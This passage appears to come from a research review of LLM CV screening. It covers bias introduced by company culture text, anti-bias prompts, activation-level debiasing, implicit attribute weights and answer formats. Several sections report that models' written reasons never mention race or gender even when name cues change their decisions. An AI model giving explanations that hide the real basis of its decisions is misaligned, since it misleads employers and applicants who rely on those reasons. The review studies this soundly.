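A model that lacks details about a job could ask for them, decline to give a score, or state its assumptions and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the replies of AI research assistants in roughly this way, with a separate category for replies that show no sign of noticing the missing details. Varshney and Ganuthula's prompt gave the model little opportunity to ask questions because it required a list of scores in a fixed format. No published hiring experiment appears to test whether asking for details leads to better decisions, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

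Employers are unlikely to notice every gap. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them. A payroll manager might not think to mention that the new officer must be in the office at the end of every month. The model may not reveal the gap either. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates ambiguous requests, which have more than one reading, from underspecified ones, which are clear but lack information needed for the answer. "Score this CV for a payroll job" is underspecified, and a model can give a confident score without mentioning the facts it assumed.

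*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Simply telling them to ask does not work very well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models instructed to ask either did so on every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their remedy is further training that rewards a question when the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely, and separately rewards the model for asking only when a request is unclear. This training requires a known correct answer, which employers seldom have for a CV. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used 700 incomplete software tasks to measure which missing details most affected success, and a similar study of hiring would face the same lack of correct answers.

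It may be easier to have the model decline to score, but it may not do so reliably. Castleman and colleagues found that the models they tested did not reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified. A prompt could also let the model abstain when information is missing, for example by telling it to list what it needs and give no score if the job description omits the required experience. Nobody seems to have tested this in hiring either. An employer could try it on complete and incomplete descriptions and check that the model declines to score only when the description is incomplete.

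A question is also useless if nobody is there to answer it, as when a system scores 300 CVs overnight, so it makes more sense to collect the details before scoring starts. Dweet, whose Nova tool scores CVs, gives recruiters an intake form for deal-breakers, meeting notes and other requirements missing from the job description. Nova gives these the highest priority. Dweet's guide contains no evidence that this improves hiring, but Nova scores every applicant against the same additions. A model that asked its questions halfway through a batch could judge the early and later CVs by different standards.

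## Adding the employer's name, culture and selectivity

Facts about the employer can change which applicants a model favours, even when the prompt tells it to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested seven models on matched CVs. The models mostly treated the CVs alike when the prompt gave no company details. Once the prompt named a company and described its culture, they recommended Black applicants for interview more often than White applicants, by up to 12 percentage points, and favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin.

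### The same CVs with and without a company

The researchers started with 120 real CVs from people in information technology and left out nine very long ones in most runs. They made four versions of each CV, using names and pronouns to signal a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. They began the prompt with "You are a candidate screening agent" and asked whether to interview the applicant, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer.

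Every prompt also included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another said it was "really really important" that race and gender should not influence the decision in either direction. A third told the model to check its assumptions and ask whether a missing qualification was necessary. The longest was a three-paragraph statement on fair hiring.

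The researchers created the realistic setting by adding that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT posts in three places and pasting in a long description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the models favoured Black applicants or women.

| Model | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, simple | Gender gap, Meta |
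| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points even in the simple setting, so not every gap there was minimal. The size of the gap also depended on the anti-bias instruction. With the Meta text, Mistral's racial gap was 4 points under the instruction against discrimination in either direction and 15 points under the one about hidden assumptions.

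Meta's careers page praises diversity, but that may not be why the gaps favoured Black and female applicants. When Karvonen and Marks deleted that part of the text, the gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same size. Culture text from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction, although both companies' pages also mention diverse views or backgrounds.

Because every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, the experiment can't show whether the instruction reduced the gaps, had no effect or helped cause them by drawing attention to race and gender. The researchers also added the company's name, its locations and text about its culture together, so any of these could be responsible for the gaps.

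The company details also made the models stricter. Gemini advanced 80% of applicants in the simple setting and 49% with the Meta text. This probably explains little of the increase in its racial gap from 0.5 points to 8.4. A stricter standard can widen a gap on its own, because when a model advances nearly everyone, few applicants are close enough to the borderline for a slight preference to matter. But if Gemini's judgments of the CVs followed a bell curve and its preference stayed the same size, the gap would have grown only to about 0.6 points.

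The paper's error bars understate the uncertainty in its figures because they are calculated as if the results for the four instructions were independent, although all four sets of results come from the same hundred or so CVs.

### A top-10% rule and the reasons models gave

The researchers next asked three commercial models for one or two sentences of reasoning before each answer. With the Meta text, the racial gap was then only 0.1 points in Gemini and 2.4 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but still nearly 4 in GPT-4o. They then added that the company had over 200 applications and 10 interview places, and that the model should accept only people in about the top 10% of IT professionals. With this selectivity rule, the gap rose to 7.4 points in Gemini and 7.8 in Claude, but only to 4.6 in GPT-4o.

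None of the models applied a 10% limit. GPT-4o advanced about 20% of applicants, Gemini 47% and Claude 62%. The researchers used the older Claude because Claude Sonnet 4 had rejected almost everyone under this rule. When few applicants pass, a modest gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. Under one anti-bias instruction, GPT-4o advanced 28 of 222 applications with Black names and 14 of 222 with White names, a gap of 6 percentage points but an impact ratio of 0.5.

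Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4, using its longer reasoning mode, changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. The reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender either.

One of these CVs described about 20 years of technical work in the military. Under the name Tamika Williams, Claude judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, giving the military background as a reason he might not reach the top tier. Either explanation would look reasonable to a manager who saw only that one.

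Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used the same CVs in a follow-up, *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which searched for hidden preferences automatically. Their software proposes a feature that might matter, writes versions of each CV with and without it, and compares the decisions. It flags the feature if adding or removing it shifts decisions significantly and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had one for applicants with Black-sounding names or affiliations, with gaps of about 3 to 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues note that requiring the models to write out their reasoning may have kept the gaps smaller than in the original study, and that the strict statistical tests discard borderline effects.

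Some models do discuss race in their reasons. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its replies, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Reading the reasons may therefore reveal a preference in one model but miss it in another, while comparing decisions on matched CVs works for both.

### Correcting the model from the inside

As a language model processes a CV, each of its layers represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Some combinations of these numbers track the applicant's race or gender. Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise those combinations so that the rest of the model would have less information about either. An invented example with two numbers is enough to show the steps, although real activations have thousands.

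1. **Average each group.** The researchers run texts about Black and White people through the model and average the activations. Suppose the average is (5, 20) for Black people and (1, 2) for White people.
2. **Find the direction that separates them.** The difference is (4, 18). The second number may be larger only because it varies more in general, so the researchers divide each number by its standard deviation. If these are 1 and 6, the result is (4, 3). Scaling this to length 1 gives the direction u = (0.8, 0.6).
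3. **Find the midpoint.** The position of an activation along u is its first number times 0.8 plus its second times 0.6. The Black average is at 16 and the White average at 2, so the midpoint, b, is 9.
4. **Move every new activation to the midpoint.** The formula is v′ = v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the activation and v·u its position along u. Suppose a CV with a Black name gives (6, 12), which is at 12. That is 3 too high, so the correction subtracts 3u, or (2.4, 1.8), leaving (3.6, 10.2). The same CV with a White name gives (2, 9), which is at 7. The correction adds 2u, or (1.6, 1.2), and again the result is (3.6, 10.2).

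The two versions are now identical, so the model can't treat them differently. Real activations don't match this exactly, because two names also differ in ways the correction doesn't change. The researchers apply the correction to every piece of text at every layer, for race and gender together.

The correction used group averages from short scenarios written by a language model, and it carried over well to real CVs. With the Meta text, the average racial gap in Mistral went from 11.6 points in favour of Black applicants to 0.6 in favour of White ones, and in Gemma-3 12B it fell from 10.3 to 0.2. After the correction, the average gaps were below 2.5 points across all the settings and all four open models.

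These averages include some larger gaps that cancel out. After the correction, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one anti-bias instruction and men by 3.2 points under another.

The correction also worked when the CVs had no names. The researchers instead added a line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the correction, they slightly favoured those from the mostly White colleges, Mistral by 1 point and Gemma-3 12B by 2. The colleges differ in more than race, but the correction was designed to remove race, so its large effect suggests that race contributed to the original gaps.

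Most of the models lost little general knowledge. On the MMLU test, scores fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

A more serious problem for an employer is that the correction can change how many people pass. With the Meta text, Gemma-3 12B advanced 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants before the correction, and 67% overall after it. Mistral's rates fell from 34% and 46% to 33% overall. Closing a gap should leave the overall rate between the two original ones, so the correction must have altered something else in the judgment, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. Nobody checked whether the candidates selected after the correction were better.

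It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers. Most employers can change only the prompt or the CV.

### Telling the model to ignore gender, or hiding the name

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, ran the same prompt with and without an anti-bias instruction, a comparison that Karvonen and Marks left out. They converted 60 American CVs into the standard Japanese format and tested each one with 12 male and 12 female names. The prompt, in Japanese, told the model it was a recruiter at a fictional company and asked for scores from 1 to 10. On average, the same CV received an overall score 0.16 points higher with a female name than with a male one. The gap was clearest in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and too small in Llama 3.3 70B to rule out chance.

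The anti-bias instruction told the models to ignore the name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The average gap fell to 0.14 points, but that drop could easily be due to chance. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, so another might work better, though this one was already very explicit.

Removing the name eliminated nearly the whole gap, but that result was guaranteed because the male and female versions of each CV differed only in the name. The models still gave identical prompts different scores about 17% of the time, even with the setting for randomness at zero. When software replaced the names with a "private person" label, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

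Removing the name is less effective when the rest of the CV contains clues to the candidate's ethnicity or gender, as it did in the redacted teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues examined. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 job advertisements from Singapore and CVs without names. They wrote one CV per job, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people in Singapore associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club and building computers, and one for a Malay woman listed Malay, traditional dance and performing at weddings.

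The 18 models, told to act as an expert hiring manager, generally favoured CVs associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. CVs associated with Indian and Malay women tended to do worst. When asked to guess the applicants' backgrounds, models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages listed, and gender mainly from the activities and hobbies.

Some of these details could be relevant to the job. A robotics club, unlike baking, is arguably relevant to software engineering. To address this, Tan and colleagues ran four models on CVs that differed only in the languages listed. The version with Mandarin did best in all four, although the difference between the best and worst groups ranged from under 1 to 13 percentage points. No advertisement required a particular language, but a model might still have treated Mandarin as useful in a country where most people are ethnically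 Chinese.

They also tested whether asking for a short explanation before the decision made the results fairer. When the models compared each CV with the original, the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points, shrinking in nine models and widening in nine. When the models scored CVs separately, the gap shrank in eight and widened in ten. Employers can't rely on written reasoning to make decisions fairer, though it can help, as it did in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, where it nearly removed Gemini's racial gap.

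### The wording of the job posting

An employer's job advertisements also convey its culture. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 postings with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and 20 with words such as "supportive" and "cooperative". When their six models acted as a recruitment agent, they gave women an average recommendation of 6.72 out of 10 with the competitive wording and 7.53 with the supportive wording. Men's averages were 6.85 and 7.11. The supportive postings were also for different jobs, such as patient care coordinator instead of regional director, but women's scores still differed by 0.69 between the two wordings when the researchers hid the job titles.

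The paper describes this as a penalty for women under competitive wording, but women scored only 0.13 points below men on those postings and 0.42 points above men on the supportive ones. The researchers tested the change for women and the change for men separately, and did not report testing whether the two changes differed.

For race, they wrote two descriptions of each of 20 jobs. One welcomed applicants from all backgrounds, while the other used words such as "polished" and "traditional", which can signal a preference for people from the same social circle as current staff.

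| Candidate | Welcoming wording | "Traditional" wording | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |

The traditional wording lowered every group's scores, and Black candidates' scores fell the most. But White candidates had the lowest average in both columns, so for the models as a whole, the wording removed most of the other groups' advantage. Mistral was an exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones with this wording.

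These numbers don't apply directly to CV screening. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated each candidate's race or gender and gave no CV, so the model had almost nothing else to judge by. It also asked how strongly to recommend the job to the candidate, and a recruiter might sensibly recommend a job more strongly to a Black candidate if the employer says it welcomes Black applicants. The study is better evidence that the wording of a posting can change group differences than that it changes who gets an interview.

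### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

The largest of these audits found much smaller gaps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan told 14 models to act as an HR hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. The prompt gave the employer's name, job title, location and date from a real entry-level posting, but no description of the employer's culture, no selectivity rule and no anti-bias instruction. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name.

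GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced White applicants 2.1 points more often than Black applicants, and men 1.9 points more often than women. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 newer models in the gender test favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the older bias and that the newest models may be moving towards neutrality. The evidence for a reversal comes from one old model, GPT-3.5, which leaned the other way in the teacher audit by Gaebler and colleagues, so the direction of its bias seems to depend on the task. The data also contain an unexplained gap between two tests that supposedly used the same prompt: gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test.

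GPT-5.4-mini gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, about 7% of the total. The average gap was near zero because these pairs split almost evenly, with 871 favouring the White name and 904 the Black one. Names could still have affected individual decisions, though some of the differences may be random variation of the sort that Hoffstedde and colleagues saw with identical prompts. Either way, the applicant's result depended on something irrelevant.

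### Why the results differ

Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because results vary almost as widely for a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which appears in several of the studies. In the table, a positive gap again means that the model favoured Black applicants or women.

| Prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Study | Applicants advanced | Race gap | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
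| No company details | Karvonen and Marks | 80% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Meta text | Karvonen and Marks | 49% | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| Meta text, with reasoning | Karvonen and Marks | 87% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Meta text and top-10% rule, with reasoning | Karvonen and Marks | 47% | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Employer's name, job title and location | Gao and colleagues | 40–45% | 0.4 | 0.0 |

In Karvonen and Marks's study, the large gaps appear when Gemini advances about half of the applicants. Gemini was at least as strict in Gao and colleagues' audit but showed almost no gap, so strictness alone is not enough to produce one. The culture text and the anti-bias instructions are both plausible causes, since that audit had neither. The audits also used different CVs and jobs, and no one has yet added the culture text and the instructions to the same prompt one at a time.

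The studies also signal race and gender in different ways. A language or a hobby may also suggest a skill, whereas a name conveys little else about an applicant. This may partly explain why the Singapore study found an advantage for men from the majority ethnic group, while most recent name-based audits found the opposite. The groups differ too, and a model's treatment of Black and White Americans does not show how it treats Malay and Chinese Singaporeans.

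Finally, gaps in scores and gaps in interview rates measure different things. An average difference of 0.16 on a ten-point scale could mean that about one woman in six scores a point higher than a man with the same CV, and the rest score the same. The interview rates would then differ by 16 percentage points if the extra point took all of these women over the employer's cut-off, but would be the same if none of them were near it.

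An employer that audits a simplified prompt can therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the prompt it actually uses. In the simple setting, Mistral advanced 86% of White applicants and 88% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.98. With Meta's text added, it advanced 34% and 46%, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths warning level.

The audit should use the full prompt, including the culture text, the selectivity rule and the answer format, with the same model version and cut-off that the employer uses for real applicants. If any of these changes, the employer needs to repeat the audit. The test CVs should vary names as well as other clues, such as colleges and languages, particularly if the employer removes names before screening.

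The audit also needs many CVs. If changing the name alters the decision in one pair out of ten, a test with 222 pairs has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so it could easily miss a gap of 3 points, the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues found.

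## Recruiter prompts that give no hiring criteria

A recruiter prompt can describe the job and the employer in detail without stating how much each qualification matters. The model still has to weigh the qualifications against each other to produce a score, and the importance it gives each attribute is that attribute's implicit weight. Researchers can estimate implicit weights from the scores alone, which is safer than relying on the model's own account.

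### How to estimate implicit weights

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model used by their employer, the freelance marketplace Malt. They told the model, in French, that it was an expert in matching software developers with projects. They then gave it a client's project brief and one freelancer's profile, and asked it to rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 and briefly justify its answer. The brief listed the skills, experience, daily rate and working arrangements the client wanted, but did not indicate which mattered most.

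The weights would be hard to estimate from real profiles because experienced developers usually charge more. If a cheap, inexperienced freelancer scored badly, either attribute could be the reason. A factorial design solves this by combining every value of each attribute with every value of the others. Here is an invented example with two attributes.

| Experience | Daily rate | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
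| 5 years | €400 | 8.0 |
| 5 years | €300 | 7.5 |
| 1 year | €400 | 6.0 |
| 1 year | €300 | 5.5 |

Freelancers with five years' experience score 7.75 on average and those with one year score 5.75, so having less experience lowers the score by 2 points. Each average includes one freelancer at each rate, so the rate can't explain the difference. Compared the same way, the lower rate reduces the score by half a point.

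The Malt researchers varied ten attributes to make 10,800 profiles, paired each with 16 briefs, and had the model score every pair three times. They then used linear regression, which finds the set of weights that best reproduces the scores:

score = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Here α is the score of a reference freelancer who fully fits the brief and has a strong reputation on the platform, a master's degree and a European male name. Each x is 1 if a freelancer differs from the reference in a particular way and 0 if not. The β beside it is how many points that difference adds or removes, and ε is the part of the score that the weights don't explain. The 2025 workshop version of *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* lists the largest effect of each attribute.

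| Difference from the reference freelancer | Effect on score |
| --- | --- |
| Too little experience (1 year) | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.19 |
| Distant skills | −0.69 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.52 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.50 |
| Different part-time or full-time preference | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
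| Experience at a small company | −0.05 |
| Experience in another industry | −0.04 |
| Female name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic name | +0.001 (not significant) |

The value of α is about 8.4, inferred from an effect that the paper reports both in points and as a percentage. Suppose one freelancer has enough experience but is new to the platform and wants to work remotely on an on-site project. Their predicted score is 8.4 − 1.19 − 0.50 = 6.71. A second freelancer has one year's experience but otherwise matches the reference, so they score 8.4 − 2.25 = 6.15 and rank lower. But a client who cared half as much about experience would give the second freelancer about 7.3 and prefer them.

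A simple sum of this kind accounts for 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores. Gemini is also an excellent screener when judged by reliability, since only 2.5% of pairs changed at all over the three runs.

### Preferences the client never stated

Some of the weights are easy to defend, since most clients would value experience and skills more than the size of a previous employer. Others are more debatable. The example brief doesn't mention reputation on the platform, yet a lack of it carries the second-largest penalty. The largest penalty is for lacking five years' experience, which the paper describes as a minimum requirement but the example brief lists only as "preferred".

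Gemini also took points off freelancers who charged less than the client had offered. One of its justifications was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although the profile stated how much experience the freelancer had. A client might instead prefer the lower rate because it would save €100 a day.

Freelancers who listed NestJS instead of the required Node.js received a smaller penalty, about 0.3 points, which the researchers also interpret as a sign of nuanced understanding. But NestJS is a framework that runs on Node.js, so a developer who uses it already works with the required technology, and a technical recruiter might well deduct nothing.

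The ranking of the weights depends partly on which values the researchers chose. One year's experience is far less than five, and a freelancer with four years would presumably have lost much less than 2.25 points. The values listed in the paper would produce 21,600 profiles, twice as many as it reports, so some combinations may be missing. If the missing combinations are balanced, the weights would hardly change.

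Asking the model how likely a freelancer is to be hired also mixes the client's preferences with the freelancer's willingness to accept. A freelancer who charges €500 might be unlikely to be hired for a €400 project because the client objects to the price, or because the freelancer would turn the project down. *Incentivized Resume Rating* (Kessler, Low and Sullivan, 2019) separated the two by asking employers both how much they wanted a candidate and how likely the candidate was to accept. The employers rated invented CVs and received matches with real job seekers in return, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The Malt researchers propose a similar experiment with recruiters but have not reported one, so there is no evidence yet on whether Gemini's weights resemble those of real clients.

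Gemini's weights also changed with the client and the project. When the brief came from a large company instead of a small one, Gemini took more points off for inexperience, for rates that differed from the offer and for mismatched working arrangements, without any request for higher standards in the brief. For remote projects, it put more weight on skills, experience and reputation. Both adjustments are plausible guesses about what such clients want, but Gemini would apply the stricter standard even to a large company with an easy project to fill.

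Changing the recruiter's first name in the brief from a man's to a woman's had no significant effect on the weights. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so it is unclear how large an effect it rules out. The result is also weak evidence about the role instruction, because the model remained a matching expert throughout and the name was just one line of the client's details. The personality prompts that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used, which are much more informative than a first name, did have an effect, with less agreeable recruiters following gender stereotypes less.

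Weights estimated for one task may not apply to another. When Gemini ranked three freelancers at a time, matching skills became by far the most important attribute, experience and reputation mattered much less, and names and education mattered somewhat more. The paper prints a copy of the scoring prompt in place of the ranking prompt, so the exact ranking instructions are unknown. In a repeat of the scoring experiment with writers of search-optimised web content, female names carried a significant penalty that they had not carried for developers.

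### Nine models reading a personality test

The missing criteria matter more in *You Are Rejected!*, because the employer's preferences were unusual. Fu and Shi used a personality questionnaire of 216 statements, each answered on a scale from 1 to 9, and a technology company's preferred answers to it. Nine models, acting as HR managers, each assessed nine candidates. One candidate gave exactly the preferred answers, and the other eight were language models that had filled in the questionnaire.

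None of the 81 ratings was a rejection, and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat, gave everyone the top rating, "Strongly Recommend". Fu and Shi conclude that language models cannot make reasonable hiring recommendations.

The HR prompt, printed in full in the paper, tells the model to act as a seasoned HR expert at a leading Chinese technology company and names the job, a software or algorithm engineer. It then asks how well the candidate's personality fits the job's requirements, but doesn't list any. It also doesn't give the company's preferred answers, a pass mark or a limit on how many candidates to recommend.

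A model could hardly have guessed what this company wanted. The company preferred a score of 3 for "I am very ambitious" and "I need to win", and 2 for "I am a perfectionist", but many employers would want higher scores on at least some of these. The missing criteria therefore explain the other seven models' reservations about the company's ideal candidate at least as much as poor judgment does.

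The choice of candidates also made rejections unlikely. The prompt for the eight model candidates described what recruiters look for, suggested that statements about teamwork and learning would score highly, and told them to aim for a "Strongly Recommend" verdict. All eight were therefore coached to fit the general picture of a good engineer that the HR models probably used. The group had no obviously unsuitable candidate, so the lack of rejections is weak evidence that the HR models were lenient.

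GPT-5-chat did give a lower rating, "Recommend with Reservations", when Fu and Shi gave it a human volunteer's answers. It cited low sociability and only moderate tolerance of stress. The volunteer's answers had almost no correlation (0.07) with the ones the company preferred, but GPT-5-chat had no information about the company's preferences and didn't reject the volunteer.

Fu and Shi acknowledge that they used a single questionnaire and did not repeat any requests. A second run might have produced different ratings. A better test would include some clearly unsuitable candidates, run each assessment several times, and compare the results with and without the company's requirements in the prompt.

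### How many applicants pass when there is no cut-off

Models are not always generous when the prompt sets no pass mark. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, whose prompt listed no requirements and set no limit on interviews, GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of the applicants and Claude 3 Haiku 25%. Ten of the 14 models advanced between 40% and 65%. (These figures leave aside gpt-oss-120b, whose rates in the study's two tests conflict.)

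Newer models differ too. Of the four released in 2026, Qwen3.5-397B advanced 49% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini advanced 78%. Using the same prompt for 1,000 similar applicants, an employer would have 490 people to interview with Qwen3.5-397B and 780 with GPT-5.4-mini.

Stating a limit in the prompt may not be enough, since none of the models Karvonen and Marks tested kept to the rule of selecting only the top 10% of applicants. A model that sees one CV at a time can't tell whether that applicant is in the top 10%.

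### Whether a capable model should work out the criteria

Someone might object that a good recruiter doesn't need a list of hiring criteria. Given only the title "payroll officer", an experienced recruiter would look for payroll experience and accuracy with figures, and a capable model should be able to do the same.

Post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make models better at picking out relevant qualifications. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two invented applicants for a vacancy. How well the applicants' job titles, degrees and skills matched those in the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the choices before post-training and 16.5% after it.

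Models can also fill in missing requirements in other kinds of work. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. In 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt left it out. They did best on formatting (70.7%) and worst on requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. Hiring criteria often apply only in certain situations too. For example, a gap in employment might matter only if a professional licence lapsed during it.

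These guesses were also less reliable when a newer version of a model replaced an older one. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably guess better.

Better guessing can't solve the whole problem, though, because employers filling the same kind of job want different things. *Skill Requirements across Firms and Labor Markets* (Deming and Kahn, 2017) analysed nearly 45 million US advertisements for professional jobs. The skills employers asked for varied substantially even within narrowly defined occupations and after allowing for industry, location, education and experience. These differences were related to pay and firms' performance, so they probably reflect real differences between jobs and not just the habits of whoever wrote the advertisement.

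A very capable model could therefore learn what a typical employer wants from a payroll officer, but not whether this employer would accept two fewer years of experience in exchange for knowledge of pension rules, because the prompt doesn't include that information. The objection applies to the obvious requirements of a job but not to the trade-offs between them, which often decide who gets the interview.

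Relying on a model's defaults could also harm applicants if many employers do it. Bone and colleagues found that 5.6% of applicants lost to the other applicant in most runs on at least nine of the ten models before post-training, and 17.3% did after it. If the models had chosen at random, the figure would be about 1%. Most of the increase probably comes from agreement about qualifications, which is partly a good thing. But post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, and 20.1% of applicants over 45 lost this consistently, compared with 14.5% of those under 35. These were fairly small models choosing between two short profiles, so the percentages don't carry over to real job markets. The models might also agree less if employers stated their own different priorities, which the study did not test.

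An employer can't tell whether a prompt is missing criteria by rerunning it and checking that the scores agree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with details removed. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically, so comparing them would not have shown that the task could be read in more than one way. Gemini's stable scores on Malt could likewise lead a client to believe, wrongly, that the prompt had enough criteria.

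A small factorial test would be more informative. For the payroll job, the employer could write eight versions of Dana Whitlock's CV, covering every combination of one or four years' payroll experience, knowledge of pension rules or none, and a degree or none. It could then have the model score each version several times in separate chats. If the degree raised the score more than the pension knowledge did, the employer would know which priority to state in the prompt, perhaps in a rubric.

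## Pass or fail, scores and checklists: an audit of four models

Once an employer has decided what matters in a job, it can ask the model for a pass or fail, a score, or a checklist of the requirements each applicant meets. *Can AI Judge You?*, by Spandan Roy, Subhabrata Majumdar and Soudeep Deb of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, tested all three formats on the same CVs. Missing qualifications changed the scores much more often than the pass-or-fail answers, but the same score could mean a pass from one model and a fail from another.

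### How the researchers built the CVs

The researchers began with 14 job descriptions from India, covering IT, law, hospital management, medicine and education. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, put each one into a standard format, sorted the qualifications into required and preferred, and wrote a baseline CV with all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. The researchers then made edited versions of each baseline CV, following the method of Castleman and colleagues.

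One of the jobs was for a backend software engineer, who works on the parts of a program that users don't see. The baseline CV described three years' work in the programming language Go and showed three required skills: building REST APIs (which let programs exchange data), automated testing, and querying databases with SQL. Three versions each lacked one of these skills, three lacked two, and one lacked all three. Seven more versions kept the required skills and added one, two or three preferred ones, such as Docker, a tool for packaging software. Including the baseline, there were 15 CVs for each job and 210 in total.

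Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged the CVs: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model judged each CV 20 times, for a total of 16,800 judgments in a single answer format. The paper does not print the prompt for this study, so it is unknown whether the prompt gave the models a recruiter role.

Fifteen experts in these fields compared CVs that had a single edit with the baselines. In only about 80% of 186 judgments did they agree that losing a "required" skill made the CV weaker or that gaining a preferred one made it stronger, even though the form highlighted the edited text. A model that doesn't react to a single edit is therefore not always wrong, and removing three requirements at once is a fairer test.

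### What each answer format picked up

The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model's average judgment fell after the researchers removed required qualifications. For pass or fail, a fall means the model shortlisted the CV in fewer of 20 separate requests.

| Model | Requirements removed | Pass or fail | 1–5 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M3 | One | 1 | 9 | 12 |
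| MiniMax-M3 | Three | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Three | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | One | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Three | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | One | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Three | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Nemotron's pass-or-fail answers are the most worrying. In 12 of the 14 jobs, it was at least as likely to shortlist an applicant who lacked three requirements as one who met them all.

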